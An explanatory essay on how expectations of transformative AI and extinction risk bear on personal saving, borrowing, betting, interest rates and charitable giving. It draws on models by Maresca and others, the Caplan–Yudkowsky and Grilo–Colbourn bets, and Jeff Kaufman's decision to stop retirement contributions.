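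The two cases have the same forecasts of when AI arrives and the same growth afterward. They differ only in the rule for dividing AI's earnings, and that difference alone shifts people from overspending to extreme saving.

The model's starting values show why the second group saves so much. Before anyone expects AI, a dollar of capital earns about 3 cents a year. If λ is 1 and AI arrives, the same dollar also brings its owner about 9.5 cents a year in wages that used to go to people, and this income grows with the economy.

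But if all households save more, none gets ahead of the others. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. All the households would prefer an agreement to save less, but each would then have a reason to break it.

A real household that believes in transformative AI may have a stronger reason to save than Maresca's model suggests. The model gives all households the same wealth and beliefs, but Maresca notes that most people probably expect the economy to carry on much as it is. If they don't save more too, a believer who does would end up with a larger share.

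Maresca calls the 80% figure extreme and thinks real people would respond much less. Many couldn't save nearly that much after paying rent. In the model, AI also takes every job at once, and a gradual change might lead to quite different behavior. Maresca also assumes, without showing it, that wealth would decide who gets AI's earnings, and works out what people would do if it did.

In the model, the interest rate settles at about 35% after AI arrives. At that rate, $171,000 would produce $60,000 a year without ever running out, while at 3.5% the same income requires $1.7 million. A fairly ordinary retirement account could then replace a salary, and someone who had not saved would miss out on that income.

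### Will people still earn wages?

Economists disagree about whether wages would collapse. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, debated the question with Trammell on Patel's podcast in 2026. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can.) Imas thinks a lot of work may survive because customers want a human to do it. A doctor might leave the paperwork to AI but still deliver the diagnosis and comfort the patient.

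In one of his experiments, people paid real money for an art print and valued it much more if a person had made it. When they heard there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell a lot, while the price of the AI-made one didn't change. He takes this to mean that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist, which mass production weakened.

Trammell expects people to spend most of their money on things other than human work. He suggested that a Mongolian imagining a rich future centuries ago might have expected people to get enough horses, yurts and yogurt and spend the rest on singers. Instead, people found many new goods to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, he accepts that the preference for human work makes the argument for a collapse in labor's share "too quick."

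The newer papers also leave the question open. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews earlier models in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse on the way to AGI, depending heavily on the assumptions. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), inequality rises at first and then falls back toward its old level if people remain essential, either because AI is only a tool or because it can do only some of the essential tasks. If AI becomes transformative and people are no longer essential, inequality necessarily increases.

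People would still have a reason to save in the future Imas describes. If human care stays expensive because patients insist on it, retirees will have to pay for it. Wages could also fall without AI making the economy much richer. Imas mentions telephone operators, whom machines gradually replaced between 1920 and 1940. Most found other work, but at lower pay. Workers who take a pay cut like that need savings more than before, but have less income to save from.

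### A trip to Italy or a share of a galaxy

In an online exchange in 2026, a researcher who expected AGI within about a decade advised people to take the family trip to Italy now. The researcher argued that if AGI goes well, they will be so rich by 2040 that the money will hardly matter, and if it goes badly, they may be dead. The researcher thought people in their thirties or younger would usually do better to spend a dollar today than to keep it until after 2050, but wasn't advising them to run up debts.

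A commenter disagreed, saying that $1,000 invested today might become $1 million by 2040 and $1 trillion by 2050. The commenter argued that it could then buy part of a galaxy, which would be worth more than any holiday. But the commenter admitted that money might be worthless by then, and so thought the choice was unclear.

For the commenter's numbers to hold, savings would have to grow about 64% a year until 2040, or 137% a year to reach a trillion by 2050. At the 35% annual growth in Maresca's model, $1,000 would become about $67,000 by 2040. Whether that is worth more than the trip depends on how much someone already rich would enjoy more money, and on the chance that their savings still count. The table assumes they will be ten times richer in 2040 even without these savings.

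| Growth of $1,000 by 2040 | Chance needed, with the logarithm | Chance needed, with an elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| To $67,000 | 15% | Spending is better even at 100% |
| To $1 million | 1% | 10% |

The researcher is therefore right about people who expect to be rich and would then have little use for extra money, while the commenter is right about people with ambitions that even great wealth wouldn't satisfy, such as owning a galaxy. But large returns don't by themselves give a small investor a larger part of the universe, because if everyone's investments grow a thousandfold, someone who invested $1,000 still owns the same fraction of the total.

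The researcher also doubted that ordinary people would be allowed to keep such a share. The commenter's plan works only if ownership is concentrated enough to shut out billions of people, yet the very richest still respect the property of someone with a few hundred thousand dollars in stocks. This is a good objection to saving for a galaxy, but it applies less to saving for rent and medical care during the change to an automated economy. The researcher also recommended an emergency fund.

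### If someone takes the savings

A government could take people's wealth to share it, or a small group could take it and keep it, with quite different consequences for a saver.

Trammell and Patel want a steeply progressive tax on capital, which would fall mainly on the largest fortunes. A person with a modest retirement account might keep nearly all of it and also receive a payment funded by the tax. Their savings would then be worth less to them, but only because they were better off. Trammell and Patel think such a tax could be easier to justify than today's taxes on work, since society would no longer need to reward people for working hard. But investors could move their capital abroad, so the tax would need international agreement. Governments of countries without large AI companies could also have little to tax.

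Seizure leaves the saver poor, but the risk has to be very high to justify spending everything now. In the owners' future in the first table, a saved dollar is worth $40, so a 50% chance of losing it reduces its expected value to $20. The expected value falls below $1 only if seizure is more than 97.5% likely.

Imas worries that people who live on a government check are at the mercy of whoever is in power. He sees an advantage in giving everyone shares instead, because shares come with property rights. Private savings offer similar protection, as long as the government respects those rights. Patel pointed out that it's hard to know which shares to choose, since Anthropic's could become worthless while some unknown robotics company takes over. Savers who buy only today's leading AI companies face the same risk, which a broad fund reduces.

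In the LessWrong discussion that Annapurna started about retirement saving, the commenter StanislavKrym argued that fear of ending up in a permanent underclass is a reason to lower the chance of one emerging, or of falling into it, rather than to save less.

The final table sets out what each belief about the future favors, for someone who expects to survive.

| Belief about the future | Choice it favors |
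|---|---|
| Everyone gets a large income that grows faster than investments | Save less |
| Everyone gets a large income, but investments grow much faster | Save less if easily satisfied, more if not |
| Owners get most of the income and small savers keep their property | Save more, mainly in a broad stock fund |
| A small group will almost certainly seize people's savings | Save less, but keep an emergency fund |
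| Wages fall without much growth | Save more while still earning |
| AI changes the economy slowly | Save as usual |
| AI disappoints and share prices fall | Save as usual or more, and not only in stocks |

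## Why do people who expect extinction not borrow heavily or bet on it?

If expecting extinction is a reason to save less, it might also be a reason to borrow, because no one would have to repay the debt after extinction. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, writes that he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, and that people who took this view seriously obviously would. Cowen asks why people who expect extinction don't bet against the stock market.

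Borrowers still have to repay if the world survives, and a bet against the market pays only if prices fall while money is still useful.

### Betting against the market

Someone who bets on extinction in the ordinary way can't collect if they win. Suppose Alice bets Bob $100 that AI will kill everyone by 2030. If she is wrong, she pays him, and if she is right, they are both dead. She can only lose money, so she should refuse the bet even if she is 99% sure.

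Short selling has a similar problem. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back for less before returning them. The short seller gains nothing if share prices stay high until everyone dies, and could lose a lot of money if AI makes companies much more profitable first.

In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen recommends the safer approach of buying put options, which give their owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date. If that price is far below today's, the option is cheap and pays only if the market falls a long way. Cowen suggests that worried people spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on these options and keep the rest invested as usual. He was answering the writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some risk that it kills everyone. Chivers thinks betting against the market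 would be a terrible idea in the first case and pointless in the second.

Cowen replies that most of the bad scenarios include a period of alarm in which people could cash in their options before anyone dies. He had argued in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024) that people who say the end will come as a complete surprise are predicting that nothing in the years before it will persuade even a few more investors. He asks why, in that case, they are already so sure. In 2026, someone objected that AIs will control all infrastructure before any human starts worrying. Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026) that the objector was already worried.

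This is a good reply to anyone who claims there will be no warning at all. Soares doesn't quite claim that, since he welcomed the Hugging Face incident as a public illustration of his argument. But worry can spread without lowering share prices. A professional trader who hears the case for extinction may reason that nobody will collect the profits if it is right, and that they could lose their job over the trade if it is wrong.

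The value of the options therefore depends on the chance of a crash that leaves time to spend the money. An option that returns 20 times its cost in a crash, and nothing otherwise, is worth buying if the chance of a crash that year, from any cause, is above 5%. Someone who sees a 6.7% annual risk of extinction, but thinks only one such disaster in ten would cause a crash well beforehand, should add 0.7 percentage points to the usual chance of a crash. If they also expect an AI boom, they may think ordinary crashes are less likely than other investors do, and the two adjustments could cancel out.

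Cowen adds that if the world ends suddenly, people who bought the options out of savings will not have lowered their standard of living. That is true, but if humanity survives and there is no crash, ten years of options at $10,000 a year will have cost them $100,000 of their retirement money.

Many people who worry about extinction are betting that share prices will rise. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, says they have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They expect AI to become transformative and see some chance that it then kills everyone, but the first belief matters more for share prices. An investor who disagrees with them would say that AI is a bubble.

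Cowen doesn't accept such purchases as evidence, because shares tend to earn a normal return even for people who buy them for the wrong reasons. He is right that owning Nvidia is weak evidence of whether someone expects extinction, but so is not betting against the market, if the person expects a boom first. Cowen himself comes close to agreeing with the investor Victor Niederhoffer that nobody should ever bet against an asset on balance.

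Another idea, from an online discussion, is to bet on policies that would make survival more likely, such as a US moratorium on data centers before 2030. Worried people would win the bet if the moratorium passed, when they expect to be alive to spend the winnings, and lose it if the moratorium failed, when they expect to have less time to use the money anyway. They should therefore accept slightly worse odds than other bettors would. But money tied up in the bet can't pay for a campaign to get the moratorium passed, and someone like Soares would probably consider the campaign a better use of it.

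### Paying the pessimist first

*Betting on bad futures* describes a workable bet on the end of the world, proposed by the economist Garett Jones. The optimist pays the pessimist at the start, and the pessimist pays back a larger sum if the world doesn't end. If it does end, the pessimist has at least had the money to spend.

Caplan made a bet like this with Yudkowsky, Soares's coauthor. Caplan (2017) announced that he had paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless unaligned AI ends the world before January 1, 2030. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* specifies that Caplan wins if biological humans are still on the Earth's surface, and that if either man dies, his heirs take his place.

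Let p be the chance that the world ends in time. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky gains $100 and expects to repay $200 × (1 − p), so he breaks even at p = 50%. If he discounts the repayment at an interest rate of r a year after inflation, he breaks even over the thirteen years when

p = 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2

Vasco Grilo, who had replied to Denkenberger's post about retirement saving, made a larger bet in 2024 with Greg Colbourn. Colbourn thought AGI was zero to five years away and about 90% likely to lead to doom. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organization he chooses. Grilo counted the length of the bet as 3.67 years, so the same formula applies with 3.67 in place of 13.

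| Interest rate after inflation | Yudkowsky's break-even chance of extinction | Colbourn's break-even chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |

Each bet is in effect a loan that the pessimist doesn't have to repay if everyone dies, and otherwise repays double. Money doubles over the term of Yudkowsky's bet at an interest rate of about 5.5%, and over the term of Colbourn's at about 21%. At those rates, their break-even chances are zero.

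But nobody has to repay a bank after extinction either. A pessimist who can borrow for less than the bet costs, or who has savings to spend, should do that instead of betting, however likely extinction is. The figures in the table apply only to people without a cheaper source of cash. Caplan similarly describes his side of the first bet as mainly a bet that inflation-adjusted interest rates will stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could have doubled his $100 without betting against Yudkowsky.

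Critics told Colbourn that he could have borrowed €10,000 and repaid about €15,000. He answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because his rental income was small and irregular. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise, and he risked losing the collateral if its price fell. He thought there was about a 50% chance that he would never have to repay Grilo, so he expected to roughly break even before interest. He also thought €10,000 would do far more good at PauseAI in 2024 than €20,000 would in 2028.

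### Default and small stakes

Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year, and was much more concerned about whether Colbourn would pay. At the 5% a year he expected from shares, his €10,000 would have grown to about €12,000. He needed to receive at least 60% of the €20,000 to match that, and he expected to get 90%.

The pessimist can't easily remove this risk. If Colbourn had locked up €20,000 to guarantee the repayment, he would have had €10,000 less to use than before the bet. He looked into using his house as security but heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. So the other bettor has to trust the pessimist to repay, and the more certain a pessimist is of dying, the less reason they have to keep enough money to do so.

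That tends to keep the stakes small, and small bets are weak evidence of belief. Yudkowsky risked $200, a low price for the publicity. The bet was also partly a joke, since its terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky would rather the world survived and was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to save it.

Colbourn's stake was a hundred times larger, but he said a major reason for the bet was to show how serious he was and encourage others to take the danger seriously. The bet is therefore good evidence that he cares about the cause but weaker evidence of the odds he believes in. He later accepted a second bet from Caplan, who paid him $250 in 2026 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. That amounts to borrowing at 19% a year or more, and Colbourn may again have accepted the terms to draw attention to the danger.

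The economists who tested Harold Camping's followers also used small stakes, but varied the size of the later payment. Yudkowsky and Colbourn each accepted a single ratio of two to one. Even if money had been their only motive, their bets would set only a lower limit on how likely they thought extinction was.

### Why not take out a large loan?

For someone who values a dollar of spending equally in every year they are alive, the highest interest rate worth paying on a loan rises with the annual risk of extinction. At Soares's 6.7% a year, that rate is about 7.2% after inflation. At Hubinger's 1.05%, it is about 1.1%, which is less than almost any lender would charge. Even Soares's figure could justify a low-interest loan but not credit card debt. The limit falls as the debt grows, because repaying a larger debt would leave a survivor poorer.

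Mowshowitz advises against heavy borrowing. Suppose a loan is due in 2033 and the world is still here. Borrowers who intend to repay it must keep enough money, or be sure of earning enough, to do so, which means they have gained little they can freely spend. Those who don't intend to repay it face financial ruin if the forecast is wrong or comes true too late.

Timing is a serious problem even for people who are right about the danger. Someone who borrows $100,000 at 10% interest, with no payments due for ten years, will then owe about $259,000. If they expected extinction in year eight and it comes in year fifteen, they could spend up to five years bankrupt. A ten-year loan taken out in 2015, when Soares gave his very wide estimate of when AI would arrive, would have come due in 2025.

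Mowshowitz points out that the debt might also fall due just before money could affect how AI turns out. He thinks even Yudkowsky's view, that AGI seems inevitable by 2050 and would almost certainly kill everyone, doesn't justify much debt without a very good use for the money. Colbourn thought he had such a use, but a few better holidays for an ordinary borrower wouldn't be one.

His exception is a mortgage, ideally with a rate fixed for a long time. Mortgages cost less than most other personal loans, often get favorable tax treatment, and give the borrower a home to live in if the world survives. Suppose someone borrows $300,000 for thirty years at 6%. If everyone dies after ten years, the borrower will have paid about $216,000 and will never repay the $251,000 still owed.

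The fixed rate also helps if AI makes the economy grow quickly and interest rates rise. If market rates jumped to 10% soon after the purchase, about $205,000 invested at that rate would cover all thirty years of payments on the $300,000 loan. But higher rates might also reduce the value of the house, and Mowshowitz warns that buying a house ties up money and makes it harder to move.

### What interest rates would show if investors expected extinction

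If most people followed the argument for borrowing more and saving less, interest rates would rise. Lenders would have less money to lend, and more people would want it. Chow and colleagues argue that expecting rapid growth has the same effect, because people who expect to be much richer later also want to spend some of that wealth now. The result is clearest in the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. With the logarithm from the two-period model, it is roughly

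r = ρ + M + g

where ρ is impatience, M is the annual extinction risk and g is the yearly growth in people's spending. The table assumes that everyone shares the same belief, that ρ is 1%, and that spending otherwise grows by 1% a year.

| Shared belief | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| No extinction risk, ordinary growth | 2% |
| 10% chance of extinction within a decade | About 3% |
| 50% chance of extinction within a decade | About 9% |
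| Growth of 30% a year, no extinction risk | 31% |

In their original 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

Rates have not come close to 9% since. Forecasters surveyed in 2026 expected the US central bank's rate to be about 1% after inflation, up from 0.7% in January, according to Haver Analytics. This is a short-term rate, so it is only a rough guide to beliefs about the next decade. In *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, Klein (2026) compares the present with the productivity boom that began in the mid-1990s and argues that real rates are too low if another boom is coming. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March,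 Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth had not shown up in interest rates.

An investor who thinks the market is wrong could bet on higher rates by selling long-term bonds short. If the real rate rose from 2% to 9%, an inflation-protected bond that makes a single payment in twenty years would lose about 73% of its value. But the bet is expensive to hold. A commenter on the 2023 post pointed out that a fund making a triple-sized bet against long-term US government bonds had lost about 85% in ten years.

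### Bond yields and new AI models

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether US government bond yields changed around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until it matures, so yields fall when prices rise.

Yields fell around the releases of new models, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if the releases made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction. Andrews and Farboodi found that the fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus moved their median date for general AI earlier. Yields showed no clear change around the 13 releases after which the date moved later.

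In a simple version of the standard model, the average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered investors' estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money stops mattering) by about 0.1 points. Over the 30 releases, the drop in that estimate adds up to 2.93 points, so it must have started at 2.93% or higher, which is about 26% over a decade. It is hard to believe that investors thought the chance was that high in 2022 and then largely changed their minds as AI improved.

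A lower estimated chance of extinction can't be the whole explanation. Ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds would both be worthless after extinction, so if investors had changed only their estimate of that risk, the prices of both kinds with the same maturity date would have moved by the same proportion. But for maturities of about nine years or more, ordinary bonds gained relative to protected ones. Investors may have started to expect lower inflation.

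Economists have since offered several explanations for how yields could fall even though investors expect more growth. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that growth from AI would improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer. But Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of insurance against a US government default mostly didn't move as this theory requires.

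Another explanation is that AI's gains go mainly to people who own shares, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to earn less and want to save more. In a model Maresca built in 2026, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to almost zero, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In Maresca's earlier model, competition for wealth pushed interest rates up. Since one economist can get opposite results from two reasonable sets of assumptions, whether interest rates rise or fall is not a reliable sign of what investors expect from AI.

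Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of models that developers keep private and rose around releases of models that anyone can download. A theory based only on how fast AI is improving doesn't easily explain that difference.

The low level of interest rates is more informative than these small movements. If the people who own most of the world's wealth shared Soares's forecast and acted on it, real rates would probably be far above 1%. But a minority who expect extinction can't raise rates much, because they can spend only their own money and whatever they can borrow.

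They also can't expect to get rich by being right. A bet on higher interest rates pays off only if other investors change their minds in time. Otherwise, the money stays tied up until everyone dies. Markets are usually good at gathering information because investors who notice a mistake can profit from correcting it, but here that incentive is weaker. So low rates are fairly good evidence that most investors don't expect extinction soon, but weak evidence that they are right. A sharp rise in real rates could come from investors expecting a boom, or from more government borrowing, rather than from fear of extinction.

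## What do others who expect advanced AI soon do with their savings?

Some people who expect advanced AI soon have stopped saving for retirement, others save roughly as usual, and at least one couple is giving its savings away. Their choices depend partly on how likely they think extinction is, but also on how much they already own and what else they could do with the money.

### People who save little or nothing

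In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gave Wong a reason similar to Soares's. He expected full automation by the time he could draw on retirement money, "if we're around." Hendrycks was about 30, so his forecast was about the 2050s and much weaker than Soares's.

It also combines two expectations, and only the "if" is a clear reason to save less. Full automation, by contrast, could make savings useless or more valuable than ever, depending on who receives the income.

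A guest at a London party in the summer of 2022 later wrote about meeting an alignment researcher there. As the guest recalled it, the researcher said that nobody where he worked took more than the minimum pension, despite the government's incentives, because they all doubted they would need it. The story is secondhand and the organization is unnamed, and the guest warned readers that it came from a so-so memory.

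If "minimum" meant the legal minimum, these researchers were still saving. UK employers must enroll most staff in a pension. Workers can opt out, but for those who stay, the minimum contribution, including the employer's share, is normally 8% of earnings between £6,240 and £50,270. On a salary of £60,000, that comes to about £3,500 a year, or 5.9%. In the two-period model of saving under extinction risk, that is the right saving rate for someone who would normally save 15% but thinks they have about a 35% chance of living to use the money.

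Steven Adler, who led safety work at OpenAI, wrote in the post announcing his departure that when he thought about how much to save for retirement, he couldn't help wondering, "Will humanity even make it to that point?" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He called himself "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development, but he didn't mention changing how much he saved.

Staff at AI companies often receive shares as part of their pay, which are another form of savings. Coxon gave up the chance to own shares in Anthropic, one of the world's most valuable AI companies. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), employees must stay six months before any shares become theirs, and he resigned after four months (longer than the six weeks Ian Bremmer mentioned). He left because he objected to the job, so his choice is weak evidence of how he thinks other people should prepare for old age.

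### Accounts from online forums

LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum have hosted several discussions where people describe how their AI timelines changed their lives. Respondents chose to take part, and people who had changed nothing had less to write about, so the replies aren't good evidence of how common any choice is. They do help explain how people get from a forecast to a decision.

The table gives six replies from *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a LessWrong discussion from about 2022.

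| What the person expected | What they did about saving |
|---|---|
| Everyone will be dead soon | Saw no point in planning for retirement |
| A decent chance of dying within ten years | Invested in AI companies and gave more away |
| Very capable AI in 5 to 10 years | Gave up an extremely high savings rate and spent more |
| More likely than not to be dead by their 40s | Kept savings for a period of mass unemployment |
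| Developers solve alignment or everyone dies | Held a broad index fund as a hedge |
| Not stated | Cut 401(k) contributions and invested money within easier reach |

The fourth person was a recently qualified doctor in India, who thought very capable AI would either fix everything or kill everyone, and that savings would matter only if AI arrived slowly and put people out of work for years. The doctor thought this probably would not happen, but prepared for it because it was the only case in which preparing would help. The doctor planned to gain citizenship within about seven years in a country rich enough to support people who had lost their jobs.

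The investor with the index fund listed four conditions for the hedge to pay off: developers solve alignment, governments provide little or no universal income, shares keep producing returns, and money remains useful. If each condition had a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones held, all four would hold about 6% of the time. Even a 6% chance is enough to justify saving the first dollar under the invented figures used earlier, in which a saved dollar was worth $40 in a future where only owners prosper.

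Some of the changes had causes besides AI. The person who gave up an extremely high savings rate had been aiming to retire very early, then took time off during the pandemic and found that not working didn't suit them. Another respondent kept a regular job and continued to save, mainly because they would feel anxious without savings. This respondent was also planning a long-postponed trip to Thailand and leaned against getting a mouth guard for teeth grinding, since the discomfort would come now and the benefit years later.

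In a similar discussion around the same time, one person had opted out of workplace pensions. Another had lowered their savings target from 70% of their income to between 30% and 50%, which is still far more than most people save. A third, who compared the change in their expectations to a terminal diagnosis, kept saving for retirement but spent more freely, threw more parties and moved into AI work. One couple put off having a second child indefinitely, and a 34-year-old stopped buying longevity supplements because any effect was decades away.

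Others changed very little. CyrilB (2025) asked the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?*, and few people replied. One of them, a university teacher named Ulf Graf, saw a high risk of some great threat to humanity in the near future but planned to carry on as always, with family and a job worth loving, however much time was left.

### The case for keeping a normal life

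Mowshowitz defended a similar view in 2023. He advises worried people to keep saving most of what they otherwise would. He prefers to think of saving as building up assets, because money might give people influence in a strange future well before they reach old age.

Much of his argument concerns the years before anything happens. He thinks living as if there were no tomorrow can be fun for a day or perhaps a month, but soon feels empty. He argues that people who haven't prepared for a normal future will worry about it, and that those close to them have reason to worry too. It is also harder for people to admit they were wrong about AI if that means facing ruined finances.

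Mowshowitz added that even under the most extreme forecasts he had seen, which gave a high probability of doom within a decade, people would have enough time to feel the costs. Soares has a forecast of this kind, and those costs have already had about ten years to build up for him.

How much of their normal saving people should keep up depends on how cautious they are. In the two-period model, with a 50% chance of survival, someone who usually saves 15% should save only just over half as much as normal, but a more cautious person should save about three quarters as much, which fits Mowshowitz's advice well. Mowshowitz is also less certain about timelines than Soares, and thinks it plausible that transformative AI will not arrive for decades.

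He advises against buying shares in any AI company that might be short of money, because the investment would help it build dangerous systems faster. He makes an exception for Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which have so much cash that their share prices hardly affect what they can spend. Savers who follow his advice can therefore still invest in much of the AI boom.

### Kaufman's change of mind

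Jeff Kaufman used to save normally but has decided to stop, and he has published his reasons and his household accounts. He was a software engineer at a large technology company until 2022, and now works at a nonprofit on an early warning system for engineered pandemics.

At first, he expected AI to bring serious changes within two to five years but mostly ignored this in his private life. He paid into a pension, booked dance performances a year ahead and bought solar panels on the basis of past returns. He reasoned that how well he saved would hardly matter if AI made everyone rich or killed everyone. He thought his personal choices would matter most if AI was no more transformative than the internet, so he planned for that future even though he didn't think it the most likely. For similar reasons, Kaufman (2024, *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines*) encouraged other people with short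 timelines to keep using retirement accounts.

By May 2026, Kaufman had instead concluded that he and his wife, Julia, should stop contributing to their retirement accounts and donate that money. He was persuaded by writing *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (Kaufman, 2026), which reports that they gave away $142,488 in 2025, or 81% of their income. They had been giving about half since 2014. To give more, they took $72,000 out of their ordinary savings, while still putting $51,564 into retirement accounts.

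He still thought savings would improve the couple's lives only if the world stayed fairly normal, but he now considered that much less likely. He also calculated that they already had enough. If they used their savings to pay off the house, they would have about $1 million left, which could provide roughly $40,000 a year. Rent from parts of the house would bring their income to about $100,000 before taxes and other costs. In 2025, they spent about $31,000 on everything except housing, childcare, taxes and donations.

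Kaufman's forecasts are much less gloomy than Soares's. He put the chance that he would die in a global catastrophe at about 10% by mid-2028, 20% by 2030 and 25% by 2040, and stressed that these were rough guesses. One reader thought the first figure should be below 1%. On Kaufman's estimates, most of the risk through 2040 comes by 2030, and if he is alive then, his chance of dying in a global catastrophe in the following decade is only about 6%.

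A 25% chance of dying before retirement would not normally be a reason to stop saving. In the two-period model, someone who normally saves 15% should save 11.7% instead. Kaufman's decision depends much more on the wealth he already has and on what he thinks donations can achieve. Neither he nor Soares wants to make new retirement contributions, but their forecasts are very different, so you can't infer either man's forecast from that choice alone.

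The weakest part of Kaufman's argument is that he considers only a disaster, great wealth for everyone and a fairly normal world. When he forecast what 2028 would look like, he gave a 35% chance to "weird futures" in which people are alive but things are not clearly good, and 10% each to disaster and to a very good outcome. Weird futures could include a world where income goes mainly to people who own capital. He acknowledges that a bad future short of extinction is the largest risk to his plan, but doubts that moderately higher savings would make much difference.

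This is reasonable for Kaufman, who already owns a house and has a large retirement account. He would be fairly well placed in a world that rewards people who own assets, unlike someone with $20,000 in the bank. One reader of *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* on the Effective Altruism Forum, who had much smaller retirement savings, found the post slightly worrying and wondered whether to build a more solid pension instead of giving more. Kaufman's net worth had grown 18% after inflation that year because of the stock market, and another reader pointed out that a couple whose net worth rises while they give away most of their income must be close to being able to retire.

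Kaufman keeps most of the retirement money in funds that track the whole market. A reader urged him to move it into AI shares, which had been rising much faster. Kaufman replied that he doubted he could judge prices better than other investors, and that he would need the money most if AI slowed down, when AI shares would do badly. This is a good reason for someone with his view of the future to diversify. Someone who mainly fears losing their wages to AI has more reason to own the companies that would profit from it.

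### Giving as a rival to saving

In *When should an effective altruist donate*, the philosopher MacAskill describes three options for people who want their money to do as much good as possible. They can give now, invest and give more later, or borrow to give now. Investing is attractive because $10,000 growing at 5% a year after inflation becomes about $16,300 in ten years.

Waiting is the better choice if

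q × R × e > 1

Here q is the chance that a donation can still help at the later date, R is the factor by which the money has grown, and e is how much good a dollar does then compared with now. With ten years of growth at 5%, R is 1.63. If the donor sees a 50% chance that it will be too late, a dollar given then would have to do at least 1.23 times as much good as one given today for waiting to be worthwhile. If a later dollar does only half as much good, the donor should give now even if q is 100%.

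So a person can be certain that humanity will survive and still have a good reason to give away money they would otherwise have invested, if they think the best opportunities to help will soon pass. Kaufman believes this is true of AI. He expects very powerful systems soon and wants to influence how they arrive. He also expects people who have grown rich from the AI boom to start giving much more, and thinks money donated now can build the organizations that will spend those larger gifts well.

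Donating to reduce the risk is nearly the opposite of fatalism. Someone certain of extinction would have no reason to donate to prevent it, and might as well spend the money on holidays. A donation is worth making only if money can still affect the outcome. How much a donation reduces the danger matters more than how large the danger is, as in Gowers's calculation about mathematicians who move into AI safety.

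Mowshowitz accepts that people who can improve the outcome by spending now should care much less about having money later. But he wants them to stay "financially intact, in case you are later offered leverage," meaning an unusually good chance to influence events. He and Kaufman disagree mainly about when money will be most useful. Kaufman's approach is better if the important decisions about AI come in the next two years, but if they come in the 2030s, people who have given everything away will have little left to contribute.

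They also have to choose whether to give the money away or spend it on themselves. Mowshowitz suggests doing the most important things on a bucket list early. Denkenberger points out that if AI goes well, those experiences should become easier and cheaper, which is one reason he prefers to donate the money.

Giving also has risks. Kaufman told a reader that the couple had recently favored political donations, and it is hard to tell whether these reduce the danger from AI. US donors can't deduct political donations, so if Kaufman donated money he would otherwise have put in a pre-tax retirement account, he would lose part of it to income tax.

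Donating money may also matter less than the work a person does. When Kaufman worked in the technology industry, the couple gave about $440,000 a year in today's dollars, according to figures he published in 2022. His move to a nonprofit reduced their giving by far more than the $51,564 they could add by stopping retirement contributions. He thinks the change was well worth it, because many projects need dedicated people more than money.

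Kaufman does not expect to draw on savings like this for long, because he predicts that by 2028 the couple will have given away all their savings outside retirement accounts. He thinks they will probably still be able to donate more than half of what they earn, since their youngest child will be in school and childcare will cost much less.

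## What is gained and lost by skipping a retirement account?

Soares doesn't save for old age, and he doesn't pay into a retirement account. These are separate choices, though the news stories treat them as one. Someone can save without a retirement account by buying shares through an ordinary investment account, and can sell those shares whenever they like.

A forecast of extinction matters much more to how much people save than to which account they use, because extinction would make every account equally worthless. The choice of account depends mostly on whether they are likely to want the money before retirement age, and on taxes, penalties and employer contributions.

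### The US rules

US savers can choose between two tax treatments. With a traditional account, they pay no income tax on the money they put in, but they pay it on everything they take out. With a Roth account, they put in money they have already paid tax on, and withdrawals after age 59½ are normally tax-free. Either kind can be a 401(k), which an employer offers, or an individual retirement account (IRA), which people open themselves.

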